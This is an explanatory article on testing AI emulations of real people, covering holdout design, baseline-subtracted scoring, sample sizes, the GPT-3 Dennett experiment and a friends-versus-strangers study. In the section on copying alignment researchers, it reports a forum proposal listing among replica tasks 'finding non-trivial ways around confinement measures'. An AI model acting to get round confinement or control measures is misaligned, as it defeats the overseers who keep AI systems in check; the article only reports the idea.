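# Testing whether an AI emulation of a specific person holds up on new topics and later writing

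## What the tests measure and how they are scored

An emulation is a language model that answers questions or writes as a specific real person, called the original. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue any text it is given. ChatGPT runs on one. Researchers and hobbyists also call emulations digital twins, clones or replicas, and have made them of philosophers, judges, AI researchers, survey respondents and themselves. In an early serious test, experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work tried to tell his answers apart from those of a 2022 model of him.

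*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalised agents, which are tools fitted to a user's preferences, from personal agents, which replicate the user's voice and reasoning. An assistant that keeps a note of its user's diet is personalised. An emulation should also answer questions as the original person would. This is fairly easy when the person has already answered the question in print. It is much harder to achieve, and to check, when the subject is missing from the emulation's material or the answer appears only in something written after that material was collected.

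### Ways to build an emulation

Prompting is the simplest method. The builder puts a description of the person, or some of the person's own words, before the question and instructs the model to answer as that person. This does not change the model, and the builder can use only as much text as the model can take in at one time. Park, Zou and colleagues did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), using transcripts of two-hour interviews that averaged about 6,500 words.

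Retrieval gets around that limit by using a program to find the passages in the person's writing that are relevant to each question and put only those in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training an existing model further on the person's writing, so that its internal weights shift toward producing text of that kind. Builders often combine the methods.

Which method works best seems to depend on what the test asks for. Guo and Metaxas (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, emulated a volunteer from more than ten years of private messages. Fine-tuning better reproduced the style of daily chat, while retrieval and related memory methods did better on questions about opinions and preferences. Similarly, the writer Gwern Branwen reports in the 2026 essay *Guardian Angels* that a model trained on a document often fails to use its contents, even when it would have answered correctly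 with the document in the prompt. Branwen's explanation is that fine-tuning tends to store a fact along a single path, so the model can't recall it when a question approaches it differently. Yet Branwen also reports, from personal experience and without a score, that putting 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of Branwen's writing in the prompt does not make a chatbot write like Branwen.

On a new topic, no method has material from the person on that subject to draw on. Retrieval, for example, can only return passages about other subjects. The emulation's answer must then come from a generalisation about the person or from the underlying model's default behaviour.

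### The proposal to copy alignment researchers

Some of the interest in emulations comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. *Project “MIRI as a Service”*, a forum post from March 2023 or earlier, proposed a "poor-man's version of mind uploading" for the field's researchers. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on the problem.) The recipe has four steps:

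1. Collect everything the person ever wrote.
2. Fine-tune the smartest available language model on it.
3. Accept the result as an incomplete but useful replica.
4. Make a better replica whenever a better model comes out.

The post lists tasks one might give such a replica. A few, such as summarising a piece of MIRI's research for a newspaper, require only what is already in the archive. Most require more, such as finding non-trivial ways around confinement measures that somebody has just put in place, or explaining how a newcomer's solution to alignment could go terribly wrong. The original person never wrote about that solution, so the copy's value depends on its judgment on topics the archive doesn't cover.

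A reader's comment under the post suggested judging the emulation by putting the same questions to it and to the researcher, seeing how far the answers differ, and having the researcher rate the model as a substitute on several dimensions. Most of the later experiments are versions of this test.

The idea came back in 2025 in *why there is still one instance of eliezer yudkowsky*, which claims that a top model given a person's writings and a clever prompt "starts thinking like the person", and asks why nobody had yet copied MIRI's co-founder. A sceptic replied that a good replica is hard to make. A model fine-tuned to talk like someone would still make things up, lose track and fail to learn from experience, as language models ordinarily do, so it would be as poor an alignment researcher as any other model. Another commenter, who regularly has models criticise drafts as Yudkowsky, found that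 the answers lacked his unusual insights.

Neither side had measurements. Models have become far more capable since that exchange, which weakens the sceptic's case about research ability in general but gives less support to the claim that an emulation resembles the original person. A better underlying model gives better answers whoever it is emulating, so a test has to separate that improvement from any gain in resemblance.

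### Style, known opinions and new judgments

An emulation's answer can match the person's in style, in an opinion the person had already put on record, or in a judgment on something new. Tests differ a great deal in which of these they measure.

Conversation tests tend to measure style more than opinion. Wellyanto and colleagues asked people to tell someone they knew from an impersonator in the same text chat. The players relied on vocabulary and word choice, traits such as curiosity, and biographical facts. The researchers set the topics, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that players couldn't identify the person by asking about, for example, last year's birthday present. A friend can recognise the person's style under those conditions, but can't mark the opinions right or wrong without a record of what the person thinks about the topic.

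An emulation can also fail only on style, and could in principle still share all of the person's opinions. *PersonalBench* (2026) measured style using tools that included a neural network trained to recognise authors. With prompting alone, the model's own style was so strong that its output was further from the target author's style than random human authors' styles are from each other.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, tested whether emulations that talk more like specific people also judge more like them. They emulated 710 people from recorded video calls between strangers, simulated first conversations between the emulations, and compared the predicted liking with the ratings real pairs gave after a real call. With prompting alone, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.277. To make each emulation talk more like the person it represented,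 the researchers then trained the model on the people's own speech and added a person-specific adjustment to its internal activity. In the prespecified comparison, the correlation changed by −0.077 (95% interval −0.192 to 0.039). In an exploratory second round, it fell by 0.183, with an interval that excluded zero.

This is weaker evidence for a split between voice and judgment than it first appears. Emulations with the speech training repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, and the personal adjustment didn't fit the owners' held-out speech any better than leaving it out. The experiment tested two common ways of imitating a voice, so it doesn't show what a really good imitation would do.

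A test of judgment on a new matter must use held-out material, meaning questions or texts that the builder keeps from the emulation during construction and uses only for the test. If the person's answer is in the prompt, the searchable archive or the fine-tuning text, the emulation may simply have looked it up, and a matching answer won't show whether it did. Withholding the answer mostly rules this out, but people repeat themselves, and an opinion missing from one text often appears in another. Park and colleagues withheld the survey answers they wanted to predict, screened all 54,694 pairings of survey item and interview question for near-duplicates, and removed 27 items. The interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored items and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten.

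### Holding out later texts and holding out topics

The usual way to hold material out in machine learning is to set aside documents at random. For one person's writing this is an easy test, because a randomly chosen document closely resembles some of the remaining ones, such as the previous month's version of the same argument or another reply to the same critic. *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences* (2026) showed on a set of daily diaries that conclusions based on random splits can differ substantially from those based on future days or unseen people, and are sometimes the opposite.

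A temporal holdout is stricter. The builder fixes a date, gives the emulation only earlier material, and tests it on what the person wrote or said later. A topic-disjoint split divides the person's work by subject, so that no topic appears in both the building material and the test. Either can be had without the other. Take an essayist who has written about prisons for twenty years and about fishing quotas now and then, with the date fixed at the start of 2025:

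| Text used for the test | Temporal holdout? | Topic-disjoint split? |
|---|---|---|
| A 2025 essay on prisons | Yes | No |
| A 2011 essay on fishing quotas, with everything else on fishing removed from the building material | No | Yes |
| A 2025 essay on fishing quotas, with the same removal | Yes | Yes |
| A 2011 essay on prisons, drawn at random | No | No |

Published studies use both designs. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) uses the time-based splits of LaMP, a standard benchmark for personalised models whose tasks include writing news headlines and titles for scholarly papers. These splits test later writing but not necessarily new topics, since a journalist's next headline may well come from the same beat. Park and colleagues used something closer to a topic-disjoint split in their personality test. To predict a person's extraversion, for instance, they removed all of that person's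 answers about extraversion from the survey material in the prompt.

The 2025 prisons essay tests whether the emulation can match a person who may have changed their mind or learned new facts. It does not show that the emulation can handle topics the person had not already written about. The fishing essay does test that, but only if the topic is absent from the writing used to build the emulation, which is hard to ensure because topics overlap. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024), which covers programs that decide whether two texts share an author, describes a fan-fiction dataset whose supposedly unseen topics shared names and keywords with the training topics. Programs scored about as well on those topics as on ones they had seen. Similarly, removing every piece the essayist wrote about fishing would still leave the paragraph on fishing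 rights in an essay about property.

The 2011 essay has another weakness. Even if the builder kept it out of the prompt, the underlying model may have been trained years earlier on a copy from the internet. This is leakage, meaning any route by which a test's answers, or information that gives them away, reach the model beforehand. A temporal holdout protects against this route only if the fixed date falls after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or no text.

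### Scoring against a model that knows nothing about the person

The model is scored on held-out questions, most simply by the share on which it gives the same answer as the person it emulates. This score alone can be very misleading, because people agree about a great deal. In the survey by Park and colleagues, choosing the most common answer to each question for everyone matched a person's answers 59.3% of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested models on personality questionnaires, concludes that low average error is not in itself evidence of individual behaviour. In many of its set-ups, the models' answers stayed close to those people give in general, or to those the model would give without any information about the person.

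The remedy is to run the same language model on the same task with nothing about the person, and subtract. That version is the generic model, and the difference is the individual gain:

individual gain = S(emulation) − S(generic)

A positive gain shows that the personal material helped, but not that it had to come from this person. Papers by another researcher in the same field might have helped as much, by indicating which field the questions came from. An other-person control checks for this by giving the model a different person's material. Ye and colleagues gave each emulation one sentence stating how highly its owner had rated past conversation partners. The emulation's ratings of a new partner then correlated with the owner's at 0.284. With another person's history, the correlation was 0.005, so it mattered whose history the emulation received. The emulation also relied heavily on that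 history. A simple statistical combination of the owner's past ratings and the rating the emulation gave without that history did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.301.

The size of a gain depends on how much room there was. People do not answer consistently, and Park and colleagues found that their participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. This figure is the self-consistency ceiling. Dividing by the distance from the generic model to the ceiling gives

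normalised gain = (S(emulation) − S(generic)) / (ceiling − S(generic))

A score of zero means the emulation is no closer to the person than the generic model is, and a score of one means it matches the person as well as the person's own second attempt does. Scores can also be negative. Park and colleagues calculate the same kind of fraction for personality traits, but their baseline is a model that knows the person's demographics. That model's predictions correlated with people's traits at 0.73, compared with 0.86 for a model given the full interviews and surveys and 0.95 for people's own retests. The added material therefore closed 59% of the gap between 0.73 and 0.95.

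The ceiling is more a convention than a hard limit. Someone who picks answer A eight times in ten and B otherwise will agree with their own earlier answer 68% of the time, while a model that always picks A will match them 80% of the time. A normalised gain slightly above one therefore doesn't prove there was an error. A ceiling is harder to set for essays and research papers, which usually have no retest because nobody writes the same essay twice from scratch. As a substitute, Ye and colleagues gave the same model the real conversation instead of the simulated one. It scored 0.321, compared with 0.277 from the simulation, and the difference is a rough limit on how much a better simulation could have helped with that model as the reader.

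### An example with 40 questions

Suppose the emulated person answers 40 held-out multiple-choice questions, then answers them again two weeks later. The generic model matches the first set of answers on 24 questions, the emulation on 28, and the person's own retest on 34. The scores are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. The individual gain is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, and the normalised gain is 0.10 / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.4.

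A press release could report that the emulation agrees with the person it emulates 70% of the time, or that it closes 40% of the gap. Readers should look at how the two models did on each question before believing either figure.

| | Emulation matches | Emulation misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model matches | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Generic model misses | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 28 | 12 | 40 |

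The emulation correctly answers 8 of the 16 questions that the generic model missed, and misses 4 of the 24 that the generic model got right. The two models have the same result on the other 28 questions, so McNemar's test, the standard test for this situation, uses only the 12 disagreements. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. Twelve tosses can fall in 4,096 ways, and 1,588 of those are at least as lopsided as eight to four. The exact two-sided p is therefore 1,588 / 4,096, or about 0.39, which means that two equally accurate models would produce a split at least this lopsided more than a third of the time.

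The p-value depends on the losses as much as the wins. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an invented case of eight wins and one loss, for which the same arithmetic gives a p of about 0.04. With twelve disagreements, p falls below the customary 0.05 only if the split is at least ten to two. The exact test is somewhat strict, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that it has considerably less power than other versions, including the mid-p test. Here the mid-p value is 0.27, which is still well above 0.05.

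A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference on each question, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions and taking differences cancels out that shared difficulty. This gives a standard error of about 0.09 for the gain, compared with 0.11 if the two totals are treated as coming from separate tests. The 95% interval is roughly −0.07 to 0.27. Dividing by 0.25 gives about −0.3 to 1.1, so the emulation could be clearly worse than the generic model or as good as the person's own retest.

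How many questions would be enough? Suppose the true gain is 0.10, the models disagree on 30% of questions as they did here, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power, in the jargon) at the 5% level. The difference on a single question is +1, 0 or −1, and its variance is 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.29. Miller's formula then gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.29 / 0.10² ≈ 228

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare two screening tools on the same patients. The version of the formula in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi, gives 233 questions. The test therefore needs about 230 independent questions, and rather more if the exact test is used. Detecting a true gain of 0.05 would take more than 900. By the same formulas, the smallest gain that 40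 questions can reliably detect is 0.22 to 0.24, nearly the whole distance from the generic model to the ceiling.

Few people will answer 230 questions twice, and real tests of single emulations are often far smaller. In the chat game of Wellyanto and colleagues, friends and colleagues of the emulated author chose the author over the emulation in 13 of 20 rounds (p = 0.26), a result the researchers call only suggestive. One way to get a larger sample is to pool many people with a few questions each. This can show that a method of building emulations works on average, but not whether the emulation of a particular researcher is any good.

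Asking the model each question several times makes its score somewhat more precise. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score, and further repeats can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

### Why questions on one topic count for less

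All of these numbers are valid only if the questions are independent, and questions about the same topic are not. Suppose the 40 questions cover eight topics, with five questions each. If the emulation has picked up the original's general attitude to nuclear power, it will tend to win all five questions on that topic, and if it has the attitude backwards, it will tend to lose all five. The eight wins in the example might then come from two topics and the four losses from one. Counted by topic, the result is two wins to one loss, which could easily happen by chance.

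A standard approximation turns this into a number. With m questions per topic, and a correlation r between the results of questions on the same topic, n questions carry the weight of

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. If r is 0.5, the 40 questions are worth about 13. Matching the weight of 230 independent questions would take about 690 questions spread over 138 topics.

The effect is large in ordinary benchmarks too. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it. Ignoring the grouping there is equivalent to overstating the number of questions about ninefold. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing, from the same year, that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60%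 too small. The same paper puts several paraphrases of each question to a model and calculates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. For an emulation, the unit to resample is the topic, so if the original is willing to give 40 answers, one question on each of 40 topics will usually give a more precise result than five on each of eight.

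## The model of Daniel Dennett, judged by experts on Dennett

Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, was an American philosopher who wrote mainly about consciousness, free will and evolution. In 2022, with his permission, a small team trained a language model on most of his work and tested whether people who knew that work well could tell the model's answers from his. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports that experts picked out Dennett's real answer 51% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had predicted at least 80%.

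The press treated this as a successful impersonation. The experts' mistakes are more informative than their average score, because on at least one question they seem to have rejected Dennett's own answer for not sounding enough like his books.

### Ten fresh answers and forty machine answers

The team fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, going through the roughly three million tokens four times. *How far can we get in creating a digital replica of a philosopher?* (Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, 2022), a pilot paper, describes the preparation. The team removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, cut the text into pieces of at most about 750 words, and trained the model to produce each piece from an empty prompt. This teaches a model to write as Dennett did on the subjects he covered, but doesn't specifically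 teach it to answer questions.

Dennett himself wrote a paragraph-long answer to each of ten questions, including whether people have free will, whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain, and what he valued in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. He wrote the answers for the experiment, so neither GPT-3's original training data nor the fine-tuning text could have contained them. Having Dennett write new answers is the best feature of the design, because it rules out the most direct kind of leakage and makes his own words the standard, rather than somebody's interpretation of him. The test was a temporal holdout but not a topic-disjoint split, because Dennett had been publishing on these themes for decades.

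The team presented each question to the emulation as part of an interview transcript and let it continue from the point where Dennett would speak. If Dennett's own answer was X words long, they cut the machine's text at the first full stop after X − 5 words. They discarded texts that were too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which excluded about a third of the outputs. They kept the first four answers that passed, whatever their quality. They also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that nobody could identify Dennett by his punctuation.

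Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, first reported the experiment on his blog in *Results* (2022). A few days later he added that he had made three mistakes in cutting the forty machine answers to length. The mistakes affected the question the experts found hardest and the two they found second and third easiest, so he judged that dropping those questions would not materially change the result.

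A fine-tuned model might also score well by reciting its training text. To check, Schwitzgebel and colleagues ran the machine answers through the plagiarism checker Turnitin and searched for strings of words that also appeared in that text. They found little overlap, so the emulation mostly wrote new sentences, though the opinions in them could still have come straight from Dennett's books.

### How good is 51%?

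Three groups took the test:

| Group | Number of people | Questions each | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett, nominated by him or by Strasser | 25 | 10 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 10 | 48% |
| College-educated online participants | 98 | 5 | about 24% |

No expert got all ten right, and only one got nine.

The line-up format makes the emulation look better than it would in a direct comparison. An expert goes wrong if any one of four machine answers looks more like Dennett than Dennett's does, so the emulation gets four attempts at each question. A standard model of choice from psychology, Luce's rule, gives a rough conversion. It assigns each option a weight and assumes that people pick an option in proportion to its share of the total. If each machine answer has a weight of 1, Dennett's answer needs a weight w such that

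w / (w + 4) = 0.51

which makes w about 4.2. Against a single machine answer, experts would then pick Dennett's 4.2 times out of 5.2, or 81% of the time. The 80% that the researchers had predicted for the line-up corresponds to 94% in a one-to-one comparison. The rule ignores differences between questions, so these figures are only approximate. Still, they suggest that an expert shown one answer from each source would usually have been right.

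For the same reason, the score depends on how the team selected the machine answers. A reader of the blog suggested that if an expert had hand-picked the best quarter of them, the other experts would have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that the success rate would have fallen, but doubted it would have fallen as far as chance. Someone using an emulation as a source of ideas might well filter its output this way, but a person who asks it one question and acts on the reply gets an average answer, which in this test was clearly worse than Dennett's.

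After each guess, the experts also rated all five answers on a scale from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say"). In the preliminary figures in *Results*, Dennett's own answers averaged 3.5 and the machine's 2.3; the published paper gives 3.73 and 2.34. Dennett's score is a useful reference point because the experts didn't find even his own answers fully typical of him. The ratings aren't independent of the guesses, because an expert who has just picked an answer as Dennett's is likely to rate it highly.

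The experts' average score is also less certain than one would expect from 250 judgments, because they covered only ten questions. Success rates on individual questions ranged from 20% to 80%. With that much variation, the choice of questions alone gives the average a standard error of about six percentage points, so ten different questions on similar themes could easily have raised or lowered the score by ten points.

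### Clues that have nothing to do with opinions

The blog readers scored almost as well as the experts. Many of them knew a good deal about the subject, as 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. But the comments under the blog post show that some people relied on other clues.

In his answers, Dennett referred to fellow philosophers as "Dave" and "Jerry". Partway through the quiz, one reader realised that the real Dennett used first names for people he knew, while a model trained on his books would use surnames. A reader could use this difference to pick out Dennett's answers without knowing anything about his views. The team had removed differences in punctuation and length, but couldn't remove this clue without rewriting his answers.

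Two other readers relied on their ideas of how machines write, and they reached opposite conclusions about the same tongue-in-cheek jump in Dennett's answers. One, who had never heard of Dennett, found such jumps too clever for a computer. The other, who was familiar with GPT-3, took it for the machine's tendency to drift into a related subject.

The way Dennett wrote his answers may have added to the confusion. He knew they would appear beside machine-written ones, and one commenter wondered whether he would have answered differently in an ordinary interview. Another pointed out that most people know Dennett from his books and papers, where he would rarely be so quippy. Schwitzgebel accepted that short written answers may be denser than what Dennett would have said aloud or put in a longer work. A fresh answer from the person is the best available standard for an emulation, but Dennett wrote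 each of his only once, for an unusual purpose. He was not retested, so there is no self-consistency ceiling to show how much his answers would have varied.

### Could a robot have beliefs?

The hardest question for the experts asked whether we could ever build a robot with beliefs, and whether a chess-playing machine's beliefs differ in some important way from a person's. The votes were as follows:

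| Answer, in brief | Written by | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Some existing robots already have beliefs and desires; see the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT | Emulation | 11 |
| A chess computer differs from a person, but its internal representations are just as much a fiction as anything else we might invent to explain it | Emulation | 8 |
| Today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents; to make a robot with beliefs, have a baby | Dennett | 5 |
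| It is possible but very difficult, and perhaps nobody is working on it | Emulation | 1 |
| You should build a robot that can learn, reason and act on its beliefs | Emulation | 0 |

The second answer was one of those cut to the wrong length, and was longer than the rules allowed.

The experts had good reason not to pick Dennett's answer. In the 1970s and 1980s he became famous for the intentional stance, the idea that something has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect it. By that standard chess programs have beliefs, and Dennett explicitly included them. He also liked to cite Brooks's robots. An expert who remembered all this would reasonably pick the first answer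 and reject the third.

Schwitzgebel returned to the case in a 2025 essay, *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (DigiDan was the team's name for the emulation). He argues that the emulation's answer may have been truer to Dennett's body of work than Dennett's own answer. By the end of his career Dennett had become much more sceptical about AI, and warned about "counterfeit people" made with language models. These warnings were a small part of his published work, so they had little influence on either the emulation or the experts.

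According to the 2022 blog post, Dennett told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added another sentence to his answer. He still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, and that we can predict them by attributing beliefs to them. This suggests that some of the apparent conflict with his earlier books came from compressing a complicated view into a joke. The vote is therefore weak evidence that Dennett had changed his mind about belief, and better evidence about the judges, most of whom rejected his sincere answer in favour of one that fitted those books.

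The machine's four answers were also inconsistent. According to one, robots with beliefs already exist. According to another, perhaps nobody is even trying to build one. The same problem had appeared in the pilot study, when the team asked the emulation what Dennett would say about whether AI could have phenomenal consciousness, meaning an inner felt experience. Two of the four replies leaned towards yes and two towards no. None made the point that Strasser and colleagues thought most characteristic of Dennett, that AI consciousness is possible in principle but "phenomenal consciousness" is a misleading idea even for humans. A single answer from such an emulation is therefore only one of the varied opinions it could give to the same question.

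### Do people have free will?

On free will, 11 of the 25 experts again chose the same machine answer. The answer was that the question is huge and complex and that there are different types of freedom, such as the absence of physical constraint. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if every event has a prior cause, commonly open this way. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the answer was a plausible guess.

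The machine answer that experts chose most often gave no verdict on whether people have free will. Dennett said they do. He told the questioner that asking for reasons and weighing them already showed free will, and that without it "We'd have to institutionalize you." Another machine answer also began with a plain yes, but fewer experts chose it. A test that scored whether each answer reached Dennett's conclusion would have given the experts' favourite no credit.

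Vague answers have an advantage in this kind of test because they can't contradict anything the person has published. Builders can make them more common by accident. Strasser and colleagues found that lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, seemed to increase the number of bland replies, such as ones that began by saying there was no easy answer. An emulation tuned to please expert judges could also become vaguer, making it less useful to anyone who wants to know what the person would conclude.

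Another of the free-will answers was out of date. It described *Freedom Evolves*, which Dennett published in 2003, as a book he was still working on that would appear next year. The favourite answer on robots likewise described Brooks's group as building its robots "now". The training text combined decades of work, and nothing in the procedure specified which year the model should answer from.

### Judges who have read the same books

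An expert on Dennett knows him mainly through his publications, and the team trained the emulation on the same publications. Expert judges are therefore good at checking whether an emulation reflects what the person published, but poor at checking whether it matches the person on questions where their views have since changed. Suppose someone has changed their mind on three of ten questions, and an emulation repeats the old view on all ten. Judges who rely on the old books would give the emulation ten out of ten and the person seven.

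Strasser and colleagues had already warned in their pilot paper that authors and experts on their work may disagree about what the authors would say, so a model could seem even to experts to represent Dennett's views without doing so.

The problem gets worse on a topic the person never discussed, because the experts then have to extrapolate from the books, as the emulation does. If they approve of its answer, two extrapolations from the same evidence agree, and both could be wrong in the same way. Only a fresh answer from the person can show whether the emulation is right, and the test has to compare the content of the two answers rather than have experts pick the one that sounds right. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had collected fresh answers from Dennett, but used them only as one of the options when experts guessed which answer was his.

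Dennett himself told Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got nothing about his views right, and that he would sign on to a few of the best. His judgment avoids the experts' bias towards old books, but an answer he would endorse is easier to produce than one that matches his own. Most people would endorse many sensible statements that they would never have come up with themselves, and a compatibilist could endorse the remark about different types of freedom.

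A reader of the 2025 essay proposed fixing the problem of outdated views by giving more weight to recent writing. Schwitzgebel thought that this should be possible, but warned that putting too much weight on a small body of text can make a model's output strange or unstable. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. GPT-3 wrote its answer one word after another, but current models can reason at length before they answer, so an emulation built on the early books might now reach the later view. It might also arrive at the underlying model's opinion and present it as Dennett's.

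### Missing comparisons

Schwitzgebel and colleagues didn't test GPT-3 without the fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the fine-tuning improved the answers. This matters a good deal for an answer like the favourite on free will, which a generic model might also have given. The pilot offers only weak evidence, from an informal comparison using a version of GPT-3 a tenth the size. Strasser and colleagues found its answers substantially worse without fine-tuning, and judged the better fine-tuned ones nearly as good as a first-year student's account of Dennett's views.

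The study also had no control using a model of another person, although the team could have made one. During the pilot they had also fine-tuned models on Immanuel Kant's works and on a collection of philosophical blog posts. A model of another contemporary philosopher would have been a more informative control than the Kant model, because it would have shown how much of the experts' difficulty came from Dennett's particular views and how much from the general sound of modern philosophy.

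The pilot paper raised the idea of asking the emulation about issues Dennett had not explicitly addressed, but left for later whether this would work. The main experiment used familiar themes and answers of about a paragraph. Schwitzgebel stressed that it wasn't a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden human. He had no doubt that experts would soon have realised the emulation wasn't Dennett if they had been allowed a long conversation with it.

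### Later versions

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat with a newer model and fresh answers from a living philosopher. The closest large experiment tested literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and trained writers imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 28 expert judges, from creative-writing master's programmes, strongly preferred the human imitations when the models worked from a prompt alone. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, separately on the complete works of 30 of these authors, and the same judges picked the model's excerpt as closer to the author's style about 74% of the time. A leading AI-text detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

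That experiment did not test whether a model can predict an author's opinions, because the instructions specified the content and the rival texts came from other people imitating the author. But it does affect how we should read the Dennett result. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2025 that the emulation captured Dennett's content better than his style, and lacked his wit and sparkle. If fine-tuning can now supply much of the missing style, a repeat of the quiz would probably fool more experts even if the emulation's opinions were no closer to Dennett's.

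Language models would be harder to fool as judges than human experts. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports that in informal trials frontier models were very good at telling genuine historical passages from machine-written ones. But such judges would reject an emulation for its prose alone, however accurate its opinions were.

Emulations of other philosophers have been tested less. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's, built an emulation of him called e-Schwitz, and argues that such a system has to trade fidelity against novelty. At the extreme of fidelity it can only quote, and at the extreme of novelty its answers become random or generic. Schwitzgebel's essay describes the trade-off but gives no test results for e-Schwitz.

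Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool* describes how Kelly Truelove trained a model on the Roman poet and philosopher Lucretius and asked it about thought experiments from a 2020 survey of philosophers. These topics are new for Lucretius, but he died more than two thousand years ago, so the model's answers can't be checked against his. Dennett can no longer write new answers either. His original ten answers still exist, but the quiz and its answer key have been online since 2022, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

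## A model of one person's private messages, judged by friends and by strangers

The experts who judged the Dennett emulation knew him mainly through his books. Most people have no such experts, but their friends can judge instead. In March 2026, Guo, Metaxas and colleagues published a test in which seven friends of a volunteer and five strangers judged emulations built from the volunteer's private messages. The friends ranked the volunteer's real answers first more often than those of any emulation, while the strangers preferred some of the emulations' answers to the real ones.

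### Six answers to each question

The volunteer contributed 72,652 messages from 12,151 conversations over about ten years, roughly 1.2 million tokens in total. The researchers used them to build five emulations, all on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with seven billion weights. One used fine-tuning, one used retrieval, and one used a memory system called A-Mem, which stores past exchanges as linked notes. The fourth combined the fine-tuned model with retrieval, and the fifth combined it with A-Mem. The researchers fine-tuned only a small set of added weights because retraining the whole model on the messages made its answers much worse.

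Thirty of the test prompts were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently. The other thirty asked for opinions, such as whether the volunteer cares more about facts or opinions when reading the news. For each prompt, the judges saw the real answer shuffled in with the five machine answers and ranked all six by how likely each seemed to have come from the volunteer. The friends had known the volunteer for at least three years, and none was a close relative. The strangers had only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

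Among the friends, the real answers beat those of the best emulation, which combined fine-tuning with A-Mem (p = 0.006). Among the strangers, the emulation that used A-Mem without fine-tuning beat the real answers (p = 0.00000005). The friends were not always right, since the real answer was one of six and could be chosen more often than any other without getting a majority of the choices.

These p-values come from one-sided tests that treat every comparison as independent, although several people judged the same answers to the same prompt. If each prompt supplied five usable comparisons with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the effective sample size would be only a third of the number of comparisons. The strangers' preference would still be clear (p of about 0.001), but the friends' preference would weaken (p of about 0.07). Five is a reasonable guess, because the win rates and p-values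 reported for other pairs of answers imply roughly 240 to 300 comparisons per pair, or four to five per prompt. The result for friends is therefore much less secure than the result for strangers, and both concern a single volunteer.

### The gap between friends and strangers

When judges can't pick out the human, either the imitation is good or the judges are bad at the task. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) ran a general Turing test in Finnish. After 36 games, 17 of the judges' final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The model met the passing criterion the researchers had set in advance, but they pointed out that the score couldn't show which of the two explanations was correct.

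A stranger with a profile can judge only whether an answer suits somebody of that age, education and job, while a friend can also judge whether it suits this particular person. Both groups judged the same answers, so the difference between their rankings should reflect what the friends knew and the strangers didn't. In a hypothetical example, if friends preferred the real answer to a machine answer in 60% of comparisons and strangers did so in 40%, knowing the person would account for the difference of 20 percentage points.

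The strangers' result also makes the friends' result more impressive. Strangers found at least one emulation's answers more plausible than the volunteer's real ones, so the friends had to overcome that advantage to favor the real answers.

Friends also ranked the emulations in a different order. The version with A-Mem and no fine-tuning, which did so well with strangers, was among the worst in the friends' rankings. Without fine-tuning, the model tends to write fluent, rather chatty replies that any assistant would give. Strangers had no reason to mark these replies down because they didn't know how the volunteer types, as the friends did.

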